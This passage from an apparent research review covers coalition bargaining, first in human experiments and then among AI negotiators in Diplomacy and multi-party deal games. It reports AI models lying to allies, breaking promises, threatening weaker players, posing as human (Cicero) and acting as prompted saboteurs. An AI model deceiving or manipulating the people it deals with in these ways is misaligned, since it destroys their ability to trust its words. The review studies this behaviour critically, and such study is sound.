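| Laboratory, no early commitment possible | 0.37 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Laboratory, early commitment possible | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Governments in 14 West European countries | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.14 to 0.26 |

The experiment shows that the order of commitments can move people's behavior from one theory's prediction to the other's, even when the votes and the money stay the same. The match in the last two rows is striking, but it cannot prove that parties commit early, because Fréchette and colleagues had already found that different procedures can produce the same statistical pattern.

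### Strong partners and broken promises

Small parties may have an advantage because they cannot commit to staying in a coalition. Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, suggest that a small partner can leave at any time and bring down the government, so the large party has to keep rewarding it for staying. Their experiment instead studies a strong player who cannot reassure weaker ones.

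In one experiment, 240 participants at Wuhan University in China played in groups of four. Three weak players had 4 votes each, and the strong player had 7 in some sessions and 9 in others. In both cases the strong player needed just one weak partner for a majority, and the three weak players could also win together. The two extra votes therefore did not increase the strong player's power to form a coalition.

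In some sessions, players voted on the coalition and the division of the prize together. In others, they formed the coalition first and then needed more than two thirds of its votes to approve a division. If a strong player forms a coalition with one weak player and holds 7 of its 11 votes, the strong player falls just short of two thirds, so the weak partner has a veto. With 9 of 13 votes, the strong player can approve a division alone and take everything.

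| When players agreed on the division | Strong player's votes | Strong player in the winning coalition | Strong player's average share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the coalition | 7 | 86% | 57% |
| Together with the coalition | 9 | 95% | 64% |
| Afterwards | 7 | 93% | 47% |
| Afterwards | 9 | 49% | 32% |
| Afterwards, with messages beforehand | 7 | 91% | 56% |
| Afterwards, with messages beforehand | 9 | 40% | 26% |

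When players divided the prize after forming a coalition, giving the strong player two extra votes nearly halved how often that player was in the winning coalition. Weak players were right to be cautious, because those who joined a strong player with 9 votes received 26 per cent of the prize on average, and in 43 per cent of these coalitions the strong player offered them nothing. Three weak players who combined got a third each. Still, 37 per cent of the winning coalitions in these sessions paired the strong player with one weak player, although Ke and colleagues had predicted none. Some strong players offered more than they had to, and some weak players joined in the hope of such an offer.

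Messages did not solve the problem. Players could announce how they intended to divide the prize, but they were not bound by what they announced. Ke and colleagues called a message untrustworthy if the sender later proposed a less generous split than the one announced. Of the 103 messages from strong players, 59 per cent were untrustworthy, compared with 12 per cent of the 287 from weak players. Strong players with 9 votes claimed 49 per cent of the prize for themselves in their messages, but 70 per cent once they had a partner.

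Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to measuring betrayal. However, the rate comes from a setting that encouraged betrayal. Partners changed at random every round and players stayed anonymous, so nobody could earn a reputation for honesty. Players also only announced their intentions, and people might feel more bound to keep an explicit promise.

### Talk and vetoes

In those sessions the messages did affect the partner's share. When the strong player had 7 votes, a weak partner got 49 per cent without messages and 38 per cent with them. Any of the three weak players could provide the missing votes, and they used their messages to undercut one another.

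Free communication has a similar effect in the proposer model. In a 2014 experiment, Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let players in a one-off game send any message to any subset of the group before the proposal. About 90 per cent of coalitions were minimal. Agranov and colleagues report that behaviour in this experiment, and in another by Andrzej Baranski and John Kagel, came very close to the equilibrium. Without messages, a proposer has to guess the lowest offer a voter will take, and a wrong guess is expensive. Voters who can write privately to the proposer have a reason to offer their vote for a small share before somebody else does. Talking therefore made these groups less equal, even though it gave people a chance to appeal to fairness.

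Competition of this kind depends on majority rule, since a proposer who needs every vote cannot play one voter off against another. In 2013 Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity in groups of three playing the Baron-Ferejohn game. Proposals failed more often under unanimity, although the model predicts immediate agreement under both rules. Each voter can block a deal under unanimity, so all three have a reason to hold out even though delay shrinks the money.

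### Lasting coalitions

In the experiments described so far, each game ends with the first agreement. Tremewan and Vanberg studied what happens when people can keep changing their minds, using a close laboratory version of Ana, Ben and Cleo's circle of offers. They put 72 subjects in Vienna into groups of three. Each subject saw a triangle of small circles, one for every way to divide 12 points, and clicked on the division they wanted. For every second that at least two players had chosen the same circle, all three earned points according to that division. Players could change their choice at any time but could not talk, and the game ended after a total of 30 seconds of agreement. Each subject played 20 times with changing partners.

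| Division in the last ten games | Share of the time | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Even split between two players (6, 6, 0) | 31% | 2.0 seconds |
| Uneven split between two players | 35% | 1.6 seconds |
| Equal split among all three (4, 4, 4) | 20% | 6.3 seconds |
| Uneven split among all three | 14% | 1.4 seconds |

Players did circle from one coalition to another. About two thirds of the time, two players split everything between them, and these pairs seldom lasted. If the split was uneven, the most common next step was for the excluded player to join the one who was getting less, as Ben does when he wins Cleo's vote. By the last ten games, 78 per cent of the clicks accepting a proposal gave the player at least as much as before. Taking the better offer at once was also the best long-run policy in nearly every two-player split.

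An equal three-way split lasted three times as long as an even split between two players, even though any two players could have done better by leaving it. People who described themselves as unwilling to take risks and people who scored high on agreeableness in a personality test chose equal thirds for a larger share of their clicks. Fairness and a wish for safety both seem to have kept the three players together. Players also showed some loyalty. In the early games, each better offer that a partner had turned down made a player about six percentage points less likely to accept an outside offer, but this effect disappeared with experience.

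Coalitions last much longer when the same people repeatedly divide a new sum and can talk in between. Agranov and colleagues had 105 students at New York University play in groups of three. In each cycle, members could first message one or both of the others, then a proposer suggested how to divide 200 tokens and the group decided by majority vote. Each rejected proposal shrank the sum by a fifth. After each cycle there was a 70 per cent chance of another with the same group. In one version, the computer chose every cycle's first proposer at random. In the other, a proposer whose division passed kept the role for the next cycle if a majority voted to keep them.

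If players ignore the past, then in both versions of the game the proposer should keep 147 tokens, one partner should get 53, and the computer should draw the next proposer at random from all three players. But in the version where players could keep a proposer, the first one stayed for four cycles in 92 per cent of cases. Proposers who formed a coalition of two chose the same partner again 90 per cent of the time and usually gave that partner the same share. The third player could get nothing for the whole game.

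Other groups in the same sessions shared everything three ways. When players could keep a proposer, 42 per cent of the divisions that passed at once included all three players and 58 per cent included only two. With random proposers, 72 per cent included all three. Most coalitions of either size split the money equally among their members, which is rare in one-off games, where proposers usually keep clearly more. Chat had brought one-off games close to the selfish equilibrium, but in these repeated games the same kind of chat helped the students agree on a fair division or a lasting partnership, which they enforced with rewards and punishments. The effect of communication on fairness therefore depends on whether people expect to meet again.

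Sixty years after the RAND experiments, Nash returned to the subject with Rosemarie Nagel, Axel Ockenfels and Reinhard Selten. In their agencies method (2012), two players form a coalition when one hands over bargaining rights to the other, who then acts for both. That player can accept the third player's rights or pass both players' rights to the third. Whoever ends up in charge decides how to divide the coalition's payoff. Since the same three people play many rounds, the person in charge can take a large share now or divide the payoff more generously in the hope that the others will hand over their rights again.

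In single rounds, strong players often divided the payoff roughly in line with the Shapley value. Across all rounds, payoffs were much closer to equal because the other players tended to take power away from selfish ones. The method produces a written record of who trusted whom in each round. It also requires no enforceable contract, since a player who hands over bargaining rights has no guarantee of getting anything back.

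### Players who cannot win

Kingmaking is largely missing from this research. The experimenters paid people for what they collected, not for finishing first, so no subject was ever in Cleo's position in the ten-round game, unable to win the prize but able to decide who does. The excluded player in Tremewan and Vanberg's game also chooses between the other two players, but makes money by tempting one away and usually picks the one who will accept less.

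The evidence on spite is also indirect. A voter who turns down 12 dollars gives up money and hurts the proposer, but in the game with equal votes, refusals did not depend on how much the proposer was keeping. They did depend on the proposer's share when one player had three votes, so resentment may have played a part there. Agranov and colleagues observed a lot of punishment, but in a repeated game punishing someone can benefit the punisher later. To isolate spite, an experiment would need a player who has nothing left to gain and can still harm another player.

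The other behaviours have usable human benchmarks. Several of these change as people gain practice, so a model that plays a game once is best compared with people who are new to it.

| Behaviour | Human result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out unnecessary partners | 65 to 90% of coalitions in one-off games | Review by Agranov and colleagues |
| Proposer's share with five equal players | About 40%, against 60% in equilibrium | Fréchette and colleagues |
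| Voting for an offer at or just above the equilibrium price | 41% | Fréchette and colleagues |
| Splitting equally within a two-player coalition in a repeated game | 56% when players can keep a proposer, 81% with random proposers | Agranov and colleagues |
| Choosing the same partner again | 90% when the proposer stays | Agranov and colleagues |
| Accepting at least as good a deal as the current one | 78% of acceptances by experienced players | Tremewan and Vanberg |
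| Proposing a less generous split than announced | 59% of strong players' messages, 12% of weak players' | Ke and colleagues |

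## The first language model negotiators among several parties, 2022 to 2024

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was the first well-known language model negotiator to deal with several people at once. Diplomacy players have no money to divide, but they face the same problem as Ana, Ben and Cleo, because they need allies and any ally can leave.

### Diplomacy and Cicero

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, and each centre a power holds supports one army or fleet. A power that holds 18 centres wins, though the surviving players can also agree on a draw. Before every move, the players talk in private. Then they all write their orders in secret, and the orders take effect at the same time.

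Diplomacy has no dice and every unit is equally strong, so a lone attack on a defended province fails. If Germany wants to drive a French army out of Burgundy, it needs a second unit to support the attack, and that unit may have to be Italian. Italy can promise its support and then order something else, because no alliance in the game is binding.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), explain how Cicero works. Its language model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and learned to write Diplomacy messages from 40,408 online games in which people had exchanged nearly 13 million of them. A model trained this way imitates human players but has no reason to play better than they do. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore had a planning algorithm choose the moves, while the language model put the plans into words. During the talks, Cicero went through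 these steps again and again:

1. It predicted every other power's orders from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It chose its own best orders in response.
3. Among the orders that its conversation partner might plausibly give, it picked those that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model wrote a message that fitted both sets of orders.
5. Filters threw out messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

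The predictions assume that people want to do well but also play like people. For each player i, the algorithm looks for a strategy πᵢ that maximises

uᵢ(π) − λ D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's expected result, τᵢ is what a typical human would do after the same conversation, and D measures how far apart the two strategies are. The number λ sets the weight on human habits. Suppose that people in England's position attack 20 per cent of the time, and that attacking is worth 0.1 more than retreating. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack is 40 per cent. With λ at 0.02, it is 97 per cent.

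Cicero used a smaller λ for its own moves than for its predictions of other players, so it expected them to act on the conversation more than it did.

In one example, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero estimates an 85 per cent chance that England will retreat and pulls back its own fleet as promised. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and strikes first. If England agrees on the condition that France also leaves Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

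Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, against 82 people who did not know that one player was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of five-minute turns for talk helped to hide Cicero's mistakes.

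### How much the talking helped

A strong planner with a mediocre negotiator might have done as well as Cicero. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 180 games among seven copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four were silent. The three sent ordinary messages in some games, only messages about moves in others, and random messages from old games in others. Copies that sent only messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than copies that sent random ones, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centres.

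This is good evidence that Cicero's strength came mainly from planning. However, copies of one program can probably predict one another without talking, and Wongkamjan and colleagues did not test a silenced Cicero against people, who might have ganged up on a player that never answered them.

In 24 games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20 of them. The copies filled 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally skilled. For each of the seven powers, the copies also finished with more supply centres than people did.

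The agents were less impressive as negotiators. Wongkamjan and colleagues had people enter their planned orders before the talks began, and counted a suggestion as successful if the other player adopted a move that was not in that plan. They counted a commitment as broken if a player agreed to a move in a message and then did not order it.

| Sender and receiver | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
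|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Cicero's suggestions may have failed partly because they came from a bot. The players knew that there were bots in the game and became good at spotting them. They told 273 deliberate lies to Cicero and 45 to one another, although they sent Cicero only about twice as many messages as they sent one another.

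The rates of broken commitments are rough, since about half of the cases the software flagged were false alarms. The software also looked only for specific moves, so it missed players who agreed to an alliance without intending to honour it. Because most messages contain no promises, these rates are not comparable with the much higher rates Ke and colleagues found for untrustworthy announcements.

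People thought 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from other people. Bakhtin and colleagues had called Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this with examples from Cicero's games. Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, broke deals and wrote to one player as if it were a person with a girlfriend.

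Cicero's design helps explain how both accounts can be partly right. Cicero based its messages on the orders it planned for the current turn, but it replanned after every message. At the end of the turn it played the latest plan, even if an ally was still relying on an earlier one. For later turns, the orders behind its messages came from a model of typical human play instead of the planner, so a promise about next year did not commit Cicero to anything. The filters also blocked messages that would have warned a victim of an attack. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) classifies Cicero as deceptive because of what it led other players to believe, whatever its builders intended.

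Researchers have since used part of Cicero to detect deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) describes a detector that uses Cicero's estimates of who is winning to flag offers that look too good to be true. The detector was more accurate than a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, which classified almost half of the data as deceptive.

Cicero is weak evidence about alignment training, because its language model was never trained to be an assistant and its planner chose every move. Ordinary assistants played Diplomacy later, in experiments from 2025.

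### Six parties with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tested assistants on a bargaining exercise adapted from negotiation courses. Six parties bargain over five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a minimum total that it will accept, which is normally also the score it gets if there is no deal.

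In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a sports zone on the coast of Aberdeen, and the Ministry of Culture and Sport would help pay for it. At least five of the six parties must accept a deal, including Eventix and the ministry, so any one of the other four can be left out.

Suppose Eventix proposes a grant of 1.5 billion pounds, a partly offshore site, precautions to protect wildlife, 200 million pounds for neighbouring cities, and two union jobs for every non-union one. The table shows what each part of the deal is worth to each party.

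| Party | Grant | Site | Wildlife | Payment to cities | Jobs | Total | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 29 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 59 | 55 |
| Ministry | 26 | 11 | 20 | 15 | 2 | 74 | 65 |
| Neighbouring cities | 8 | 4 | 0 | 30 | 8 | 50 | 31 |
| Green Alliance | 0 | 22 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 47 | 50 |
| Governor | 30 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 18 | 68 | 30 |
| Workers' union | 20 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 35 | 81 | 50 |

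The deal passes with five acceptances, and the Green Alliance finishes three points below its fallback. Eventix could win it over by paying to improve the environment and giving the union only half of the jobs. The totals would then be 57, 81, 48, 77, 54 and 71, in table order, and all six parties would accept. Eventix would give up two points but receive a ten-point bonus for unanimity. The governor and the union would lose 14 and 10 points, respectively, but neither could stop the change.

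Copies of the same model usually played all six parties. They took 24 turns in random order, and each saw its own scores and the last six public messages. Before replying, each could weigh the options in private notes. At the end, the project's proposer (Eventix in this version) put forward a final deal.

GPT-4 reached a valid deal in 81 per cent of games and a unanimous one in 33 per cent, while GPT-3.5 did so in 20 and 8 per cent. GPT-3.5 often made arithmetic errors and proposed deals below its own minimum. GPT-4's success rate ranged from 15 to 81 per cent depending on how the prompt instructed it to reason. Unanimous agreement was harder with more parties, and GPT-4 reached it in 90 per cent of games with only three.

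### One greedy party, one saboteur

The standard prompts tell every party to be very open to compromise, since any deal above its minimum is better than no deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed these instructions for one or two parties. A greedy party had to maximize its own score. A saboteur would receive 150 points if the talks failed, and its prompt suggested isolating one party by backing deals that party would oppose but others might support. GPT-4 played every role.

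| Instructions | Valid deal | All six accept |
|---|---|---|
| All parties open to compromise | 81% | 33% |
| Greedy environmental party | 57% | 30% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% | 9% |
| Two greedy parties that benefit from the project | 65% | 15% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% | not applicable |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | not applicable |

Each row is based on about 20 games, so only the large differences are informative. The saboteur games also had a stricter standard for success, because the deal had to satisfy all five other parties. This may explain some of the drop from 81 per cent.

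The greedy Green Alliance cared only about the site and the environment, so it could easily look generous. It offered to support whatever the others wanted on the other three issues and asked in return for an onshore site and full environmental improvements. In the games that Abdelnabi and colleagues reproduce, Eventix came to treat these two demands as settled.

In one of these games, Eventix's final proposal gave the Green Alliance the maximum 100 points and Eventix itself 49, six below its minimum of 55. Its private notes suggest that it was counting on the bonus for a unanimous deal to make up the difference. In another game, Eventix accepted both demands, then asked for a larger grant and a smaller payment to the cities, which brought its score to exactly its minimum. This deal was worth only 54 points to the ministry, which had a veto and needed at least 65.

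The assistants' prompts had told them to compromise, so being too agreeable may not explain why they gave in. To find out what alignment training contributes, an experimenter would have to remove that instruction and see whether the parties still gave in.

A saboteur without an assigned target often stood out because its proposals differed so much from everyone else's, and the other parties tended to follow the majority. Assigning the saboteur a target did more damage to that party, lowering its score in the final deal. Targeting worked best when the saboteur wanted the same things as the two parties with vetoes and could form a coalition with them. GPT-3.5 failed to play the saboteur convincingly, so a more capable model was more dangerous in this role.

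### A replication without negotiation

*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) repeated the standard game with newer models. Over ten games, GPT-4o Mini reached a valid deal in 80 per cent, Llama 3.3 70B in 70 per cent and Qwen 2.5 32B in 60 per cent. The study then removed the other five parties from the conversation and had GPT-4o Mini play the proposer alone. It found a valid deal in 80 per cent of games when it could revise its proposal over six rounds, and in 90 per cent when it answered after one round.

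The proposer did not need to ask what the others wanted because it could infer most of this from the public description. For example, an environmental group would predictably oppose permanent damage to wildlife. García and colleagues also corrected a bug and counted 77 valid deals in the base game, where Abdelnabi and colleagues had reported 55. In 62 of the 77, no party could gain without another losing. So once the proposer has found a valid deal, the parties can usually argue only about how to divide the gains, which the success rate does not measure.

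The software votes for the parties, accepting a deal on a party's behalf whenever that party's score reaches its minimum. Only the proposer's decisions therefore affect the outcome, and the game cannot show whether an assistant would accept too little or hold out for more.

García and colleagues conclude that the game does not measure negotiation skill. That seems right for the standard version, but the results with greedy parties are still informative. The software cast the greedy Green Alliance's vote too, so the party could not carry out a threat to refuse a deal worth 50 points or more. The party could influence the outcome only through its messages, yet GPT-4's success rate still fell from 81 to 57 per cent. Taking advice from other parties can therefore hurt a proposer that does well without it. Later researchers had the parties play the game repeatedly, so that they could remember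 who had blocked a deal.

### Predicting a coalition agreement

Real coalition talks, unlike invented games, leave a record of what the parties agreed. *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents* (Moghimifar, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers six European governments formed between 2011 and 2013. For each government, two agents played the governing parties and negotiated over individual sentences from their election manifestos. In an Irish example, the Fine Gael agent rejects a Labour Party statement, the Labour agent rewrites it, and the Fine Gael agent accepts the new version. The agents had to predict whether the real coalition agreement included each sentence fully, partly or not at all.

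An agent does well at this task by reproducing history, which may require it to bargain badly. If the smallest party in the parliament with 48, 48 and 4 seats settled for 8 per cent of the ministries, an agent that predicts 8 per cent is correct. An agent that plays for that party and wins half of the ministries by threatening to join the other side would be marked wrong, even though it did far better for its party.

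A model might achieve high accuracy without bargaining. About 53 per cent of the sentences in the German Christian Democrats' manifesto were partly included in the agreement, so a program that always answered "partly" would be right more than half the time. The pretraining data may also have included text about these governments. GPT-4 labelled which sentences counted as included, so its mistakes became part of the answer key.

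The simulation also starts after the parties have chosen whom to govern with, which is the choice coalition theory mostly studies. Each negotiation has only two parties, and the researchers already know that they will govern together. Neither agent can leave to negotiate with a third party.

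## Ordinary assistants in Diplomacy and in a trading game, 2025

Cicero had a planner to choose its moves and had learned from thousands of human games. In June 2025 the media and software company Every had ordinary assistants play Diplomacy without a planner or that training. It streamed the games live under the name *AI Diplomacy*, using 18 models, seven at a time. The organisers wanted to know whether models designed as faithful assistants would keep their word while competing.

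Duffy (2025) recalls in *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work* that the harness at first gave the models long tables of territories, units and legal moves, and that they responded with random moves, many of them illegal. The developers then rewrote the tables as a plain description of who held what and which moves mattered. They also gave each model a private diary and let it rate every other player from −2 (enemy) to 2 (ally). Before each set of orders, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone.

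### o3 and Claude in the public games

In its newsletter, Every (2025) describes a game in which o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, played Italy and Gemini 2.5 Pro played Germany. For more than 40 game years, o3 told Germany that they were allies while working towards Germany's downfall. On another occasion, Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning as Germany, and o3 led a coalition to stop it. o3 also secretly protected Germany from elimination, and in the end it won the game itself.

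Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing, according to *AI Diplomacy*, the organisers' launch post on Product Hunt. The media company Every also reports that Claude models preferred peace when it meant certain defeat.

Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy*, a news report on the launch, describes a game in which Claude began as an ally of Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 persuaded Claude to change sides by suggesting a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won. Whether Claude betrayed Gemini by switching depends on what it had promised. The report doesn't identify which Claude model was playing.

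Firstpost also reports that o3 wrote in its private diary that it had deliberately misled Germany and was ready to exploit Germany's collapse. The entry is stronger evidence of deceit than a broken promise, because it records what o3 was trying to do.

Still, the organisers picked these highlights from many hours of play. Firstpost mentions 15 runs, most of which o3 won, while Every puts the number of games in the dozens. Neither outlet reports how often any model lied or betrayed another player. A model's behaviour may also have depended on which country it played and who its neighbours were, and a few dozen games among 18 models are too few to separate these influences.

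### Twenty games as France

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) compared models under the same conditions. The tested model always played France, and Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, played the other six powers. Each tested model played 20 games that ended in 1925 at the latest, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves. Its score was the number of years it survived plus its number of supply centres, with a bonus for winning early. For example, surviving all 25 years and finishing with 16 centres would score 41.

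An earlier version of the paper, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), lists scores for twelve models, none of them Claude models. o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 40.6. The smallest models scored around 30.

The same version includes the standard prompt, which instructs each power to achieve world domination by controlling 18 supply centres and to expand aggressively. If the public games used similar instructions, o3 was following them and Claude was departing from them, so Claude's peaceful play would be better evidence of a disposition acquired in training than o3's deceptions.

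However, a model can also play passively because it lacks the knowledge to attack. Mistral Small, another model with 24 billion parameters, at first told its units to stay put in 59 per cent of its orders. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to describe nearly every such order as a wasted turn and added examples of how to support an attack, and the rate fell to 24 per cent. With the final prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten before.

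The paper reports one distinctive result for Claude Opus 4, on how it rated the other players. Models usually began a game by calling everyone neutral. As they gained supply centres, they increasingly called the other powers enemies, even though the others' opinions of them stayed closer to neutral. Claude Opus 4 did not follow this pattern. This fits the organisers' impression, but a diary rating shows only how a model described its relationships. Duffy and colleagues did not include Claude when they compared promises with orders.

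### Counting broken promises

The comparison covered four models, with eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o read France's messages, picked out the promises and sorted them into four types. When there were several possible promises, only the one it was most confident about counted. A second copy of GPT-4o then read France's next orders and decided whether France had kept the promise. Attacking after promising peace counted as a broken promise, as did helping someone else's attack or failing to give promised support.

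By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2 per cent, with the other two models in between. The rate of broken promises depended more on the type of promise than on the model.

| Model | Neutrality: broken | Defence: broken | Joint attack: broken | Support: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
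| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Neutrality here means staying out of a conflict, and defence mostly means a promise not to attack. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of the strategic disadvantages of keeping a promise, since they keep the promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their options.

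Simple mistakes would produce much the same pattern. Suppose France promises to support a German attack and to leave Italy alone, then writes orders that the game engine cannot accept. If another try fails, the harness makes the units hold. France has then broken its promise to Germany and kept its promise to Italy without deciding to do either. In the benchmark games, the engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders, depending on the model.

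Invalid orders alone are too rare to explain why models broke two thirds or more of their promises of support. But support orders are especially hard to write, because the prompt lists the ways a power can support its own units, and the model has to work out how to support another power's. The model can also lose track of a promise, because it writes its orders from its own summary of the talks instead of the full conversation.

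The judges' instructions probably raised the count as well. Judges had to treat phrases such as "Let's..." and "We should..." as implicit agreements. If France suggested a joint attack, heard that Germany had other plans and dropped the idea, a judge could have recorded a broken promise. France also could not get credit for keeping a promise about next year, because the second judge looked only at the next set of orders.

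The judges were not very consistent either. Duffy and colleagues had three copies of GPT-4o, with different settings for randomness, assess the same 50 messages, and they agreed 84 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.5, which implies that the judges would have agreed about 68 per cent of the time by chance. Their actual agreement was halfway between that level and perfect agreement. All three judges were the same model, so they may have agreed on wrong answers.

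Broken promises of neutrality are the best evidence of betrayal in the table, because breaking one usually takes a valid order to attack or to help someone else attack, which a model is unlikely to write by accident. The rates for these promises range from about 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 30 per cent for Kimi K2. The two models broke nearly the same share of their promises of joint attack, so most of the overall difference between them comes from promises of neutrality. Kimi K2 promised joint attacks about twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but with Gemini's mix of promises it would still have broken about 48 per cent of its promises overall.

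Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which Kimi K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew two armies, and offered peace if it complied. Italy, played by Devstral-Small, did everything France asked. About a year and a half later in game time, France invaded anyway. This was not an error in writing orders, because France had explained in its diary how taking Rome would disrupt Italy's position and prepare for further expansion.

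In another game, Kimi K2 played Turkey and gave way to Russia, played by o3, which demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey could have defended itself, but it handed over the city. Russia then took the rest of the country, and Kimi K2 responded to its elimination by sharing intelligence with Russia. Duffy and colleagues conclude that the model bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. That may be right, but Kimi K2 also had a different country and a weaker position in this game, and people in a weak position make concessions too.

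The harness already collects information that could help separate lies from mistakes. After each round of talks, it asks the model to write down the moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. France has lied if it planned from the start to break a promise, but has made a mistake if it planned to keep the promise and then wrote the wrong order. The second judge received only the promises and the orders, so the published rates include both lies and mistakes. (Asking about intentions also reminds every model that it may break its word.) In *It Takes Two to Lie*, human Diplomacy players similarly marked which of their own messages were lies as they wrote them.

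With seven players, a power can also make conflicting promises. France might promise England to help attack Germany and promise Germany to stay out of the war, so it must break one of the two promises. Because the study could discard all but one of several promises, it may have recorded only the promise France kept, or only the one it broke. The study's method was not designed to find such conflicts, which cannot arise between one user and one assistant. Duffy and colleagues do report that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours, who are a power's natural allies early in the game and its rivals later.

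### Do friendships hold a player back?

o3 and Kimi K2 had nearly the same score, but the other players felt differently about them. Even with a large army, o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours, while Kimi K2 did not. Duffy and colleagues wondered whether these friendships were costing o3 territory, because it was reluctant to attack its allies. They had both models play the same games again without any messages.

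| Games | o3's lead over Kimi K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| With messages | 0.65 points | 0.79 |
| Without messages | 3.1 points | 0.021 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. o3 was clearly stronger without messages, but its lead with messages could easily have been chance, as one would expect if friendships restrained it. That would be a striking result, since experienced human players consider negotiation central to Diplomacy.

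But the experiment doesn't establish that messages reduced o3's lead. The lead changed by about 2.5 points, and the two p-values imply a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the change could be chance. If the change is real, it may have come from Kimi K2, because a player who threatens war unless its neighbours withdraw gets more from messages when those neighbours are small models that tend to comply. Researchers could test the friendship hypothesis directly by comparing how often o3 passed up an easy attack on an ally in games with and without messages.

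Negotiation may contribute less to programs' success in Diplomacy than to people's, and Cicero's strength also came mainly from planning. A model can do well in Diplomacy without being good at building coalitions.

### Five ways to talk to an enemy

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that much research on language models in negotiation focuses on how games end and neglects the talks. Duffy and colleagues ran one experiment on the talks alone. They set up a position in spring 1920 where all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy. Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve their opinion of it, and its prompt told it how. The methods included reasoned argument, an appeal to fairness, an appeal to empathy, a sincere apology and a lie.

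Mistral Small played all six hostile powers. DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini took turns as Turkey, with 20 trials for each method. An attempt counted as a success if a power stopped calling Turkey an enemy, even if it then called Turkey "unfriendly".

Lies and apologies worked much better than argument or appeals to fairness and empathy, which had almost no effect. But even lies succeeded only 11 per cent of the time. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most persuasive, while GPT-4.1 mini had very little success with any of the five methods.

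Turkey apologised because its prompt required it to, and apologising, like lying, did not require it to withdraw an army or give anything up. Mistral Small therefore had no good reason to treat an apology as a sign that Turkey would behave better. The experiment ended with the ratings, so Mistral Small did not have to act on its new opinion. A power that now called Turkey merely unfriendly might still have attacked it. Duffy and colleagues also point out that other models may respond differently, and Mistral Small was among the weakest players in the benchmark.

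### Trading chips in groups of three

In Diplomacy, errors and betrayals can look alike, and these experiments had no human players to compare the models with. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and language models under the same conditions in a much simpler game.

Three players each start with ten green chips and ten chips of one, two or three other colours. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns making proposals, three each. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two players decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, the trade goes to one of them at random. Everyone can see how many chips the others hold and what they have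 proposed, but nobody can send messages.

Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Ana and 90 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ana gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones, she gains 1.50 dollars and he gains 2 dollars. If she asks for eight green chips instead, she gains 3 dollars and he gains 50 cents, but he might refuse if she has misjudged what the chips are worth to him.

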